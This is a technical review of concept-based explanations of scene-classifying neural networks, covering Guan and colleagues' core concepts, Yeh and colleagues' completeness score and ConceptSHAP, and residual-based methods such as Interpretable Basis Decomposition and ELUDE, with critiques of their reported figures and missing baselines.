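Predicted scenes probably tend to have smaller concept sets because ADE20K has far more images of some scenes than others. According to Xie and colleagues, it has 1,389 images of bedrooms but only 99 of game rooms, and most of its more than 1,000 scene labels have fewer than 99. A scene with more images accumulates more labelled concepts, so more of them will match an entry in ConceptNet. Most photographs come from these large categories, so when the network misclassifies one, it will often predict a scene with a smaller set. The 78.5% may partly reflect a better match of concepts, but the published figures don't show how much.

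The same pattern appeared in other networks. On 1,000 randomly chosen images, the consistency score with scoping core concepts was 80.9% for ResNet-50, 78.6% for DenseNet-161 and 76.6% for AlexNet. The explanation may hold for many networks, or the pattern may recur because of the size of the core sets, which all the networks share. When Guan and colleagues identified the concepts with CLIP-Dissect, which names units using CLIP instead of outlines, consistency fell to 53.3% and similarity to 33.5%, while difference stayed at 86.6%.

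An image in which both scenes match equally well counts as a failure, so 50% is not quite the right chance baseline for the scores of 51.4% for identifier core concepts and 51.9% for ConceptSHAP. With the ten most common concepts, the predicted scene matched better in 43.0% of errors and the true scene in 19.1%, which leaves about 38% ties. Excluding ties, the predicted scene matched better in 69% of errors.

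So a plain frequency list, without ConceptNet, shows that misclassified photographs tend to contain things typical of the predicted scene. Its score of 43.0% looks worse than chance only because of the ties. The same method can't give the number of ties for identifier core concepts because those sets differ in size. Their similarity score of 29.6% gives little reason to think they explain errors well.

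### Correct predictions and the missing bed

Guan and colleagues also compare correctly classified images with misclassified images of the same scenes. Each image is matched with the core set of its true scene, so a smaller set no longer gives the predicted scene an advantage. The differences are much smaller than in the previous test:

| Core set | Consistency, correct predictions | Consistency, wrong predictions |
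|---|---|---|
| Scoping core concepts | 12.95% | 9.94% |
| Identifier core concepts | 53.73% | 47.33% |
| Ten most common concepts | 11.29% | 6.12% |
| ConceptSHAP | 21.04% | 18.51% |

Correct predictions cover nearly twice as many of the ten most common concepts as wrong predictions do, the largest relative difference among the lists. Guan and colleagues discount a similar result for this list because its scores are so low. The low scores are surprising, because a correctly classified photograph can be expected to show most of the ten things that are most common in its scene, and the loosest rule should pick them up. On average, the learned concepts include only about one of the ten, and the paper doesn't explain why.

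Even when the network's prediction is correct, it misses about 87% of the scoping core concepts and 46% of the identifier core concepts on average. One missing concept is therefore not enough to explain an error. This applies to the bedroom that the network classified as a utility room, an error that Guan and colleagues blame on the missing "bed".

A bed may matter more than a cabinet. Supporting the claim about beds in particular would require comparing the network's accuracy on bedrooms where "bed" is among the learned concepts with its accuracy on bedrooms where it is not. Even that would show only a correlation, because a photograph without a visible bed may also be taken from an odd angle or show a corner with a washing machine, and either could cause the error. A direct test would add a bed to the photograph, or change the activations as if there were one, and check whether the prediction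 becomes "bedroom". Guan and colleagues report neither test.

The list may also lack "bed" because the photograph does not show a bed, or because it shows one that the annotator did not outline. In either case, the method could not have found a bed, whatever the activations were.

Their second example is a misclassified living room, an error they attribute to the model's focus on books and a bookcase, which are core concepts of a library. This explanation is easier to test than one based on something absent from the image, because one could cover the bookcase and see whether the prediction changes.

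### Merging similar concepts

ADE20K has separate labels for "armchair" and "chair", and Guan and colleagues argue that such near-synonyms make explanations misleading. They place the concepts in a numerical space according to their links in ConceptNet, group nearby ones, and use one concept to represent each group. They tried four ways of building the space, with 160 to 185 groups. In every case, the units' overlap with their best concept increased, by 17.0% to 26.3%. The largest increase came with 168 groups and a method called TransE, which represents each relation as a shift from one concept to another.

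These figures are relative, although the abstract describes the gain as "over 23% point". A 26.3% gain would raise a unit's overlap from 0.050 to 0.063, an increase of 1.3 percentage points. If the 168 groups contain all 1,105 concepts, each has six or seven on average. That is more than one would expect from synonyms alone, especially since ADE20K already puts many synonyms under one label.

Merging labels can raise the overlap without any change in the network. Suppose a unit is active on 1,000 pixels and armchairs cover 1,000 pixels, with 100 pixels in both areas. The overlap is 100/1,900, or 0.053. Suppose other chairs cover a separate 1,000 pixels, and the unit's 1,000 active pixels include 100 of these too. If armchairs and other chairs share one label, the overlap is 200/2,800, or 0.071, an increase of 36%.

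This doesn't happen with every merger. If the unit were active on only 5 pixels of the other chairs, the overlap would fall to 105/2,895, or 0.036. The break-even point is 50 pixels, so the merged concept needs to match the unit about half as well as the original one. Arbitrary enlargement usually lowers the score. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025), giving a correct concept extra labels on random inputs reduced its overlap with the unit in 99.8% of cases.

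The gain is therefore probably not just an artefact of larger areas. It suggests that many units respond to several concepts that ConceptNet places close together. But merging two different things, such as beds and pillows, would also produce a gain for a unit that responds to both. It would be useful to compare the gain with that from merging the concepts at random into 168 groups of the same sizes, but Guan and colleagues do not report this comparison.

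Overlap can increase without the description getting better. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) describes units with combinations of concepts. One unit had an overlap of 0.045 with "alley" and 0.081 with "medina or kasbah or alley". The search can select concepts that raise the overlap for each unit, whereas merging applies the same groups to every unit. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods* (2024) notes that longer combinations can artificially inflate the score, so researchers fix the length or add a penalty for it.

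In *Detection Accuracy for Evaluating Compositional Explanations of Units*, Makinwa, La Rosa and Capobianco (2021) compared single concepts with combinations of three as explanations of units in a ResNet-18 trained on scenes, using the ADE20K dataset. The combination overlapped more with the unit's active area for 99.8% of the 512 units. They also measured detection accuracy, the share of images containing the concept in which the unit's active area touches it. The single concept scored higher on this measure for 56% of the units.

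The choice of outlines also has a large effect on overlap. In one comparison in *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025), replacing human outlines with those from an automatic segmentation model raised the average overlap from 0.077 to 0.269, but detection accuracy only from 0.362 to 0.369. The merged concepts should therefore also be tested with a measure such as detection accuracy, although it has the opposite weakness of ignoring activity outside the concept.

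Merging also raised both scores for wrong predictions. With the ten most common concepts, the consistency score rose from 43.0% to 58.8%, and the difference score, the share of images in which the true scene matched better, rose from 19.1% to 26.1%. Ties therefore fell from about 38% to 15%, but the predicted scene still matched better in 69% of the remaining images, the same share as before merging.

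### Disabling units

The results so far compare lists of concepts. Guan and colleagues also disable units in the network, which could provide better evidence of what it uses. For each unit and scene, they count the unit's learned concepts that are in the core set across the correctly classified images, then subtract the count of those that are not. Units with high totals are "positive" for the scene and those with low totals are "negative". They disable a unit by setting its activations to zero, a technique from Mu and Andreas.

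Disabling positive units lowered accuracy, and disabling more lowered it further. Disabling 20 negative units raised accuracy by about 1.3% on ADE20K. Identifier core concepts were better than scoping core concepts at picking out both kinds of unit. The effects were smaller on OpenSurfaces, a dataset of 25,329 photographs labelled mainly with materials and colours. Guan and colleagues think this is because concepts such as "painted" and "wood" are core concepts of most of its scenes.

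The direction of these changes is weak evidence. The procedure, as described, disables positive units for images the network had classified correctly and negative units for images it had misclassified. Accuracy on the first group starts at 100% and can only fall, while accuracy on the second starts at zero and can only rise. Disabling almost any units would therefore change accuracy in these directions.

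The size of the changes is hard to interpret without comparing it with the effect of disabling the same number of units at random, and Guan and colleagues describe no such comparison. The comparison would also have to account for how active the units are, because a unit with large active areas touches more core concepts and is probably more important to the network whatever those concepts are. The better results with identifier core concepts are some evidence that the choice of concepts matters, because they come from comparing two ways of choosing units.

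### Where the gain in accuracy comes from

Guan and colleagues claim in their abstract that core concepts improve the original model's performance by "over 26%". This figure comes from an experiment in which they train a new classifier, a support vector machine, on the network's activations, the scores for consistency, similarity and difference, and a number that combines the scenes' rankings under these three measures.

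| Classifier | Accuracy on ADE20K | Accuracy on OpenSurfaces |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 52.96% | 29.26% |
| New classifier with scoping core concepts | 66.54% | 31.62% |
| New classifier with identifier core concepts | 67.11% | 32.27% |

The best result on ADE20K is 14.15 percentage points above the original, a relative gain of 26.7%. However, the scores depend on the learned concepts, which depend on the annotators' outlines in the same image. The new classifier therefore receives information about which objects a person marked in the photograph it has to classify, while ResNet-18 receives only the pixels. In practice, nobody would have such outlines for a new photograph, so the gain does not show that the network could classify new images better.

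A list of the objects in an image is often enough to identify the scene. *Symbolic Graph Inference for Compound Scene Understanding* (Aryan, Stepputtis and colleagues, 2024) classified ADE20K images into 20 scenes using the objects found by an automatic detector. Looking up these objects in a hand-built knowledge graph gave the right scene for 65.3% of the images, and a trained search through the graph gave it for 74.5%. Neither method used the whole image or the activations of a scene classifier. The tasks differ, so these percentages can't be compared with those in the table, but they show that a list of objects could account for a large gain.

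The outlines may reveal the scene even more directly. According to Makinwa and colleagues, the concepts in this version of ADE20K include 468 scene labels. A label such as "bedroom" applies to the whole image, so it overlaps any active unit. Guan and colleagues do not say that they removed these labels. If they kept them, the true scene could be among the learned concepts and influence the scores. Their formula for reading concepts from an image also limits the candidates to concepts associated with the image's scene. If this means the true scene, the choice of candidates would also reveal part of the answer.

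There is also no result for a support vector machine trained on the activations alone, so some of the gain may come from fitting a new classifier to the dataset rather than from the core concepts. The smaller gain on OpenSurfaces, about three percentage points, doesn't show where the gain comes from, because material and colour labels carry less information about the scene, which would make both the core concepts and the outlines less useful there.

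A different experiment avoids most of these problems. Guan and colleagues retrained the networks to predict the labelled concepts as well as the scene, adding the term −Σ log P(c) over the correct concepts c to the training loss. Training uses outlines, but the finished network needs only the image. ResNet-18 improved by 3.27%, and the other networks also improved when identifier core concepts were used. This is better evidence that core concepts can help a classifier, though the effect is much smaller than the one reported in the abstract. Attributing the improvement to ConceptNet would also require training a network on an equal number of other labelled concepts for comparison.

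### Coverage of the scene and reliance on a concept

High consistency means that many of the things people associate with a scene overlap active units in the image. It measures agreement with human knowledge, as recorded in ConceptNet and ADE20K, and can be used, for example, to find photographs that are unusual for their category. But a concept's score does not depend on what the later layers do with the units' activations. Replacing only the layers after the chosen one would leave the learned concepts the same, even if the new network classified every image as a corn field.

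*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) makes a similar criticism of Network Dissection. Overlap does not show whether removing a unit would affect how the network handles the concept, so one would need to know the unit's role in the prediction.

Xie and colleagues found that a network can recognise some of a scene's objects well and still classify the scene poorly. They fine-tuned AlexNet on 16 scenes and measured how well the best combination of channels in the last convolutional layer matched each outlined object. Across the scenes, average object recognition correlated only weakly with accuracy (0.187). The network recognised the floors and ceilings of airport terminals well, with average scores of 0.585 and 0.559 compared with a median of 0.284 for all concepts, but identified the terminals themselves poorly. Floors and ceilings occur in most indoor scenes,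 so recognising them does little to distinguish one indoor scene from another.

Xie and colleagues then separated concepts that are frequent in a few scenes from those that occur in many. Accuracy had a correlation of 0.454 with recognition of the first group and −0.528 with recognition of the second. This supports the idea behind identifier core concepts, that a concept should help to distinguish scenes. It also suggests that a measure that weights every core concept equally, as consistency does, misses something important. The evidence is limited because there were only 16 scenes and the researchers chose the cutoffs between the groups to make the pattern as strong as possible.

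No direct follow-up appears to repeat the experiments of Guan and colleagues or correct for the size of the core sets. The closest recent work continues concept induction, which names units using a class hierarchy derived from Wikipedia. *Toward a neurosymbolic understanding of hidden neuron activations* (Dalal and colleagues, 2026) presents a recent version. *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN* (Sen Sarma, Akkamahadevi and Hitzler, 2026) applies the method to ten scene categories from the SUN2012 dataset.

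Unlike the learned concepts of Guan and colleagues, these names have to be accurate on new images without outlines. Sen Sarma and colleagues accepted a unit's name if the unit responded to at least 80% of the web pictures found for that name. They confirmed the names of 32 of 64 units, compared with 19 in the earlier study on ADE20K, which used a different network. A unit named "bed, pillow" responded to 80% of the pictures for that name and 34% of the pictures for other names, but a unit named "fence" responded to 99% of the fence pictures and 78% of the others. In a statistical test on further pictures, 29 of the 32 units responded significantly more strongly to the concept they were named for. The study did not test whether the "bed, pillow" unit affects the classification of bedrooms.

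## Whether the concepts suffice to reproduce the predictions

Coverage of the scene compares a network's concepts with what people know about the scene, but model completeness doesn't involve human knowledge. To test model completeness, researchers keep only the concept scores from the activations and check whether the rest of the network can still make its predictions. *On Completeness-Aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and colleagues, 2019) introduced a completeness score for this test and a method that searches for a complete concept set. Guan and colleagues call the whole method ConceptSHAP, but the original paper uses that name only for a way of dividing the score among the concepts.

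### From activations to concept scores

The test starts from one layer of a trained network. In VGG-16, an older convolutional network, the fifth stage produces 512 numbers at each of 49 positions. The numbers at each position depend on a 164-by-164-pixel square of a 224-by-224-pixel image. A concept vector is a direction in the space of these 512 numbers, as in TCAV.

To score a concept at a position, the method takes the dot product of the concept's vector and the activation vector there, both scaled to length 1. The product lies between −1 and 1 and is high when the two vectors point in similar directions. The method sets products below a threshold β to zero, because Yeh and colleagues think a low value means only that the concept is absent. It then rescales the remaining products at each position so that their squares add up to 1.

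Suppose β is 0.2 and the products at one position are 0.30 for bed, 0.40 for lamp and 0.10 for wall. The wall's product is below β, so it becomes zero, and rescaling turns the other two into 0.6 and 0.8. This keeps the ratio between bed and lamp but discards the size of their products. If only the bed passed the threshold, its score would be 1 whether its product was 0.21 or 0.90.

Using five concepts reduces the layer's 25,088 numbers to 245, five for each position. The later layers can't take 245 numbers as input, so Yeh and colleagues train a small network, with one hidden layer of 500 units, to map the concept scores back to activations. The model's later layers, which stay fixed, then compute a prediction from these activations. Yeh and colleagues keep these layers, rather than training a new classifier directly on the concept scores, so that the result depends on the model they are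 explaining and because there is less to train.

### The completeness score

The score compares the accuracy of these predictions with the accuracy of the original model:

completeness = (A_concepts − A_chance) / (A_model − A_chance)

A_model is the model's accuracy, and A_chance is the accuracy of random guessing. A_concepts is the best accuracy that any mapping from the concept scores can achieve. If s(x) stands for the concept scores of image x, r for the mapping, g for the later layers and y for the true label, then

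A_concepts = sup_r P[y = argmax_k g_k(r(s(x)))].

Suppose a model has an accuracy of 0.90 on 50 equally common classes, where chance accuracy is 0.02. If the concept scores give an accuracy of 0.812, completeness is (0.812 − 0.02) / (0.90 − 0.02) = 0.792 / 0.88 = 0.9. Completeness is 0 when the concept set does no better than chance and 1 when it matches the model's accuracy.

### Leaving out one concept

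Yeh and colleagues use an artificial example to show why they score whole sets of concepts. A model computes the exclusive or (XOR) of several concepts, which is 1 when an odd number of them are present and 0 otherwise. Each concept is present in half of the images, independently of the others.

With two concepts, bed and lamp, the model outputs 1 when exactly one of them is visible. Someone who knows only that there is a bed can predict the output with an accuracy of at most 0.5, the same as guessing, because half of the images with a bed also have a lamp. The set containing only "bed" therefore has a completeness of 0. So does the set containing only "lamp", but the two together score 1. If there are ten concepts and the model outputs 1 when an odd number of them are visible, any nine score 0, because the tenth decides whether the number is odd.

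A method that tests concepts separately would discard both the bed and the lamp. Suppose the network computes b + l − 2bl, where b and l are 1 if the bed or the lamp is present and 0 if not. A small step towards "bed" then raises the output if there is no lamp and lowers it if there is one. Of the images with output 1, half show only a bed and half only a lamp, so the TCAV score for "bed" is 0.5, which Kim and colleagues' test treats as no effect.

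A low completeness score therefore shows that the set is missing something, but not that its concepts are irrelevant. XOR is an extreme case, and a scene classifier probably doesn't combine concepts like this, since a bed makes "bedroom" more likely with or without a lamp. But milder combinations are plausible. For example, a desk may count towards "office" in a room without a bed, but towards "bedroom" in a room with one.

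### Searching for a complete set

Yeh and colleagues adjust the concept vectors and the mapping together by gradient descent. Accuracy changes in jumps, so gradient descent can't optimise it directly, and they instead maximise the logarithm of the probability that the later layers assign to the true class. This finds directions that are useful for prediction, whether or not people would recognise them as concepts.

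To make the concepts easier to interpret, they add a second term:

λ₁ × (average similarity between a concept and its K closest image patches) − λ₂ × (average similarity between two concepts)

The first part favours concepts that have a group of very similar patches, such as patches of grass. The second part discourages finding the same concept twice. K is half the average number of images per class. Yeh and colleagues recommend making λ₁ and λ₂ large while keeping completeness high, usually above 0.95.

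The term measures similarity in the network's activations, without human judgment. Patches with similar activations may not look similar to people, and a group that does look similar may still have no name. Yeh and colleagues suggest that if a set scores high but its concepts make no sense, the network may base its decisions on properties that are hard to explain. Alternatively, the mapping may be able to extract the answer from almost any set. In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) found that even random directions can give competitive accuracy.

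### Dividing the score among the concepts

ConceptSHAP gives each concept a share of the completeness score. It uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a group's earnings among its members. One adds the concepts to an empty set one at a time, notes how much each raises the score, and averages the increases over all possible orders. For a concept i in a set C of m concepts, with η for completeness, this gives

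s_i = Σ_{S ⊆ C∖{i}} [|S|! (m − |S| − 1)! / m!] × [η(S ∪ {i}) − η(S)].

Two concepts can be added in only two orders. In the XOR example, "bed" adds 0 if it comes first and 1 if it comes second, so its share is (0 + 1) / 2 = 0.5, and "lamp" also gets 0.5. Suppose instead that two concepts overlap, so each scores 0.6 alone but both together score only 0.7. Each adds 0.6 if it comes first and 0.1 if it comes second, so its share is 0.35.

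The Shapley value is the only rule for dividing the completeness score among the concepts that has the following four properties. The shares add up to the score of the full set. Two concepts that always add the same amount to the score get equal shares. A concept that never adds anything gets no share. For a weighted sum of two completeness scores, each concept's share is the same weighted sum of its shares under the two scores.

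These properties describe how much the concepts add to the score, but they do not show which concepts the model relies on. In the earlier example, the classifier responds only to beds, and every bed has a nightstand beside it. "Bed" and "nightstand" each score 1 alone and also 1 together, so ConceptSHAP gives each 0.5 even though the model ignores nightstands.

The shares also differ from the contributions in attribution completeness. Kůr and colleagues point out that ConceptSHAP divides one score for the whole dataset among the concepts, whereas attribution completeness concerns the output for a single image. A ConceptSHAP value of 0.35 for "bed" therefore does not mean that the bed contributed 0.35 to the score for any bedroom image.

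Computing the shares exactly is impractical for large sets. A set of 53 concepts has about 9 × 10¹⁵ subsets, and the definition requires finding the best mapping for each one. Yeh and colleagues estimate the shares by regression instead.

### Shapes, animals and film reviews

Yeh and colleagues first tested the search on artificial images for which they knew the right concepts. Each of 15 shapes appeared in an image with a probability of one half, in a random colour and place. The network had to predict 15 labels, which depended on only five of the shapes. One label was whether the third shape was present, and another was the XOR of the second and third.

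Each method had to find five concepts. Twenty graduate students looked at the ten closest patches for each concept and chose the shape the patches had in common. Each student judged two methods, so every method had eight judges.

| Method | Relevant shapes identified (of 5) | Automatic alignment score |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness-driven search | 5.0 | 0.98 |
| PCA | 3.875 | 0.876 |
| k-means clustering | 3.75 | 0.864 |
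| ACE, using patches | 3.0 | 0.741 |
| ACE, using image segments | 2.75 | not reported |

The alignment score measures how well the best-matching concept vectors separate patches with a given shape from patches without it. The other methods sometimes found the same shape twice, mixed two shapes in one concept, or found a shape that had no effect on the labels.

The design helps the search in two ways. The search was set to find five concepts, which is the correct number. The shapes also occurred independently of one another, unlike objects in photographs of bedrooms, where a nightstand predicts a bed. An irrelevant shape therefore carried no information about the labels, and adding it could not raise completeness.

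The second experiment used Animals with Attributes, a dataset of photographs of 50 kinds of animal, and a network with an accuracy of 0.9. The search produced 70 concepts, but some were nearly identical despite the term that discourages duplicates. Removing the duplicates left 53. One concept appeared to be grass and was important for squirrels, rabbits and bobcats. Another appeared to be an oval head with large round eyes, which rabbits, squirrels and weasels share. Other concepts were backgrounds, such as sky or sea.

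The search had the highest completeness of the methods compared, on both the shapes and the animals. This is expected, because it was the only method that optimised for completeness. Without that objective, the same search scored much lower. The user study covered only the shapes, so the descriptions of the animal concepts are Yeh and colleagues' own.

Yeh and colleagues also tested how concepts affect the output of a classifier that separates positive from negative film reviews. Four concepts had a completeness of 0.97 for this classifier. The researchers added short passages typical of one concept to the end of each review. The average output fell from 0.516 to 0.103 when the passages were typical of the first concept and contained direct criticism such as "awful". It fell only to 0.364 when they were typical of the second and contained vaguer complaints.

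ConceptSHAP gave the second concept a larger share of the score (0.306) than the first (0.280), even though the second had a smaller effect on the output. Yeh and colleagues think that the second concept may help more with mildly negative reviews, which are harder to classify. The four shares add up to 0.901, although by the definition they should add up to 0.97, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

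### True labels and the model's own predictions

Yeh and colleagues want the concept scores to recover the model's output, but their formula measures how often the prediction from the concepts matches the true label. If that prediction is "bedroom" for the bedroom that the model called a utility room, the formula counts it as a success even though it differs from the model's output.

In the earlier example, the model was right on 90% of images and the predictions from the concepts were right on 81.2%, so completeness is 0.9 however often the two agreed. They agreed on only 71.2% of images if they were never wrong on the same image, but on 91.2% if the model was right wherever the concepts were and both gave the same wrong answer wherever the model was wrong.

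Predictions made from the concepts can even be more accurate than the model's. *GCExplainer* (2021) applies a completeness score to networks that classify graphs or their nodes, and compares it with the networks' accuracy. On one dataset the concepts scored 1.000 and the network 0.952, and on another 0.967 and 0.899. If both figures for the first dataset come from the same test examples, the predictions from the concepts differed from the network's on nearly 5% of them, despite the perfect score.

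Accuracy also depends only on which class has the highest probability. If the model gives "bedroom" a probability of 0.99 for an image and the concepts yield 0.51, the prediction still counts as reproduced.

More recent work compares outputs directly, as Kůr and colleagues do in their definition of model completeness. *FACE* (2025) makes this comparison while searching for concepts. Its objective includes the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's class probabilities before and after the concepts replace the activations. This divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from the other. If it is at most ε, the absolute differences between the probabilities add up to at most √(2ε) across all classes, which is 0.2 for ε = 0.02.

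*FACE* adds this term because a close approximation of the activations can still change the prediction. Yeh and colleagues make the same point about PCA, which finds the directions that best preserve the activations. They prove that PCA maximises a version of completeness only under conditions they call extremely stringent, including that the later layers preserve all distances between activations.

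### The power of the mapping

The formula refers to the best possible mapping, but in practice researchers have to choose a type of mapping and train it, and their choice can change the score. In the XOR example with two concepts, a linear classifier can get at most three of the four combinations right, so its best accuracy is 0.75 and completeness is (0.75 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.5. A network with a hidden layer can get all four right using the same concepts, which gives a completeness of 1.

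The mapping can be large even with a hidden layer of only 500 units. If it took in all 49 positions of the VGG-16 layer at once, as the definition allows, it would have about 12.7 million weights for five concepts. The explanation shows the five concepts but not the calculation that turns them into a prediction.

*Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (2025) argues that some reported improvements come from such complex mappings. It proposes a linear mapping, which people can follow, and measures the error over all classes instead of only the predicted one. A linear mapping would score a concept set too low in cases like XOR. But if the explanation is a list of concepts with weights, the low score is fair, since a reader couldn't work out an XOR from such a list either.

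A more powerful mapping doesn't always help. Kůr and colleagues found concepts in a ResNet-50 with five methods, each with its own way of turning concepts back into activations. Training new networks to predict the outputs from the concepts reduced the error by at most about 9%, so most of the recoverable information was apparently available without them.

For a single concept that is either present or absent, no training is necessary. *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations* (2024) shows that, for a classifier h with outputs +1 and −1 and a concept c with the same two values, the best accuracy is

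½ + ½ Σ_ℓ |E[h(x) | c(x) = ℓ]| × P(c(x) = ℓ).

Suppose half of the images show a bed, and a classifier outputs +1 for "bedroom" on 90% of these and on 20% of the others. Its average output is 0.8 with a bed and −0.6 without one. The formula gives ½ + ½ (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.5) = 0.85. This is the accuracy of predicting the classifier's output, not the true label, by guessing "bedroom" when there is a bed and "not bedroom" otherwise. One could extend the calculation to several concepts by finding the most common output for each combination, but ten concepts have 1,024 combinations, and many would have few images or none.

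*Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (2022) restates the score without the threshold, so weak and negative products also reach the mapping. This extra input may raise the score of the same concept set. The chapter recommends that users label more concepts if the score is too low, but the score doesn't show which concepts to add, and the XOR example shows that adding a relevant one may not raise the score.

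### The layer, the images and the classes

Completeness also depends on where researchers split the network. Yeh and colleagues start with the layer closest to the output and move back until the user is satisfied with the concepts. A high completeness score is easier to get near the output. In many networks, the last layer computes each class score by multiplying the activations by a vector of weights for that class and adding a constant. If researchers used these weight vectors as the concepts, one per class, the concept scores would almost determine the prediction. But the explanation for classifying an image as a bedroom would be little more than that it resembles other bedrooms.

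The score is also an average over a particular collection of images. If photographs of nightstands in furniture shops were added to the collection in which every bed has a nightstand, the set containing only "nightstand" would no longer score 1, although the network and the concept had not changed.

An average over images can hide a class that the concepts cover badly. The accuracy of 0.812 in the earlier example could mean the concepts give about 81% accuracy on every class. It could also mean they match the model's 90% on 45 of the 50 classes and do no better than guessing on the other five, since (45 × 0.90 + 5 × 0.02) / 50 = 0.812. Completeness is 0.9 in both cases, but in the second the explanation is useless for understanding those five classes.

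*GCExplainer* reports a case of uneven coverage. On a dataset with eight classes of points, the concepts scored 0.678, while the network had an accuracy of 0.990. Two classes with 600 points in total dominated the concept set, at the expense of six classes made up of small five-point structures. The problem showed in the score because those six classes had many points between them, but if they had been rare, the score could have stayed high.

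Yeh and colleagues also define a score for each class, which uses the same trained mapping but only the images of that class. It can reveal gaps that are lost in the average, but it divides by the model's accuracy over all classes. Suppose the model correctly identifies only 60% of utility rooms but 90% of images overall, and the concepts reproduce its predictions for utility rooms exactly. The score for that class is (0.60 − 0.02) / (0.90 − 0.02) = 0.66, which looks like a gap in the concept set. To tell whether a low score comes from the concepts or from the model's own errors, one has to compare it with the model's accuracy on that class.

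### Other tests of sufficiency

Some concept bottleneck models have a side channel, which lets information from the image reach the final prediction without passing through the concepts. For these models, *Quantifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (2025) discusses a completeness score. The score is the information that the concepts carry about the class, divided by the information that the concepts and the image together carry about it. If the concepts carry 1.8 bits and the concepts and image together carry 2.0 bits, the score is 0.9.

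In practice, researchers estimate this score by comparing two sets of predictions, one with the side channel computed from the concepts alone and the other with it computed from the image. The score is high if the predictions are similar. But a side channel that contains only information about the concepts may still combine them in a way that nobody can interpret. The paper therefore proposes measuring how much the model uses the side channel.

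If a model already predicts from concepts, researchers can test sufficiency without training a mapping. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) keeps only the most important concepts for each image and checks whether the prediction stays the same. It also removes the most important concepts and compares the loss of accuracy with the loss from removing random ones. The tests used 50,000 ImageNet photographs and 5,790 photographs of birds, and the paper reports that a small share of the concepts provides most of the evidence for a prediction.

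A stricter test applies to a single image. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) looks for a set of concepts that, if left unchanged, guarantees the prediction whatever happens to the others. No concept in the set can be dropped without losing the guarantee. If "bed" and "wall" form such a set for a photograph, the prediction remains "bedroom" with or without the lamp, the armchair and every other concept in the vocabulary. In the XOR example, the test correctly requires the set to contain every concept. Checking the guarantee takes a lot of computation, because the number of combinations doubles with each concept outside the set and reaches about a million with twenty.

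All these tests measure whether a computer can recover the prediction from the concepts. *ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a reader can predict the model's output from an explanation, using language models in place of people. GPT-4o-mini was given explanations of text classifiers, such as one that predicts a person's profession from a short biography, and then predicted the classifier's output on new texts. Across methods of finding concepts, its success correlated positively with measures of faithfulness, including the completeness score of Yeh and colleagues.

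The agreement was too weak to choose a method by such measures alone. Singular value decomposition, a technique similar to PCA, did well on several of them, but its concepts ranked last for predicting the classifier's output, below giving no explanation. Non-negative factorisation, the technique behind CRAFT, ranked first. Poché and colleagues did not test image classifiers, and they caution that people might rank the methods differently.

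## What the concepts leave unexplained

A completeness score does not show what a concept set is missing, so some methods include a separate item in the explanation called the residual, which is the part of the activations or the output that the concept set does not account for. Researchers can measure its size and look at the images in which it matters most.

### Dividing a class's weights among concepts

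Most of these methods start from the last layer, where the score for "bedroom" is w·a + b. Here a is the vector of activations, w is the class's weights, and b is a constant. The weights are the same for every image, so an explanation of w describes how the network scores bedrooms in general.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Basis Decomposition for Visual Explanation*, write the weights as a sum of concept vectors and a residual r:

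w = s₁q₁ + … + sₙqₙ + r

Each q is a concept vector of length 1, and each s is the amount of that concept in the class. The vectors come from linear classifiers, as in TCAV, but Zhou and colleagues train these on single positions in the images, for 660 objects and parts in the Broden dataset. The method then adds concepts to the sum one at a time, always choosing the one that leaves the shortest residual. Zhou and colleagues require every s to be positive because they think people understand "bed" more easily than "not a bed".

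Multiplying both sides by an image's activations divides the class score in the same way:

w·a + b = s₁(q₁·a) + … + sₙ(qₙ·a) + r·a + b

The contributions add up to the score for any set of concepts, because the residual r is defined as whatever the concepts miss. This attribution completeness is therefore no evidence that the concepts are good. The size of r is more informative.

In one explanation of "living room", the wall contributed 24.8%, the sofa 9.3%, the table 6.25% and the residual 40.2%, with smaller concepts making up the rest. For "topiary garden", the hedge contributed 21.0% and the residual 46.0%. The other concepts for that class included "tail" and "sheep", perhaps because gardeners often cut topiary into animal shapes.

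For a ResNet-50 trained on scenes, the mean residual was 65.9%. Zhou and colleagues conclude that most of the network's behaviour lies outside the 660 concepts, but they do not say what the percentage is a share of. If it is the length of r divided by the length of w, the concepts account for more of w than the figure suggests. In the best fit, the residual is perpendicular to the concepts' part of w, so the squared lengths of the two parts add up to the squared length of w. The residual then accounts for 0.659², or 43%, of the squared length, and the concepts account for 57%.

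A larger vocabulary would probably reduce the residual, but Zhou and colleagues warn that the residual might never reach zero, because a network may use visual features that match no natural human concept. Requiring every s to be positive also adds to the residual. If sky in a photograph counts against "bedroom", no positive amount of "sky" can express that, so the effect ends up in the residual.

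Zhou and colleagues also asked crowdworkers to compare explanations of the same prediction. On average, the workers found the team's explanations more reasonable than plain heatmaps or units named by Network Dissection. Each explanation showed at most four heatmaps, so the ratings provide little evidence about how much was missing.

### Labels first, then an unnamed remainder

In *ELUDE*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) measure the residual in the network's predictions instead of its weights. They train a linear classifier to predict the network's output from the annotators' labels alone. Each label is 1 if the object is in the image and 0 if not. A penalty keeps most of the classifier's weights at zero, so the explanation stays short. Unlike Zhou and colleagues, they allow negative weights, so a bed can count against "workplace".

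They then add a second linear classifier that uses the network's activations along only a few directions. They train it after the first because, if both learned at the same time, the second could copy the network's own last layer and leave nothing for the labels to explain.

Their main tests used a ResNet-18 trained on Places365 and 112 object and part labels from ADE20K. They grouped the 365 scenes into two classes (indoor and outdoor) and into 16 broader categories. The table shows how often the explanation gave the same class as the network. Its last two rows are for networks that identify 200 species of bird.

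| Network's task | Labels alone | Labels plus unnamed directions |
|---|---|---|
| Indoor or outdoor | 95.7% | not needed |
| 16 groups of scenes | 46.2% | over 75% (8 directions) |
| Birds, concept bottleneck model | 29.4% | over 80% (8 directions) |
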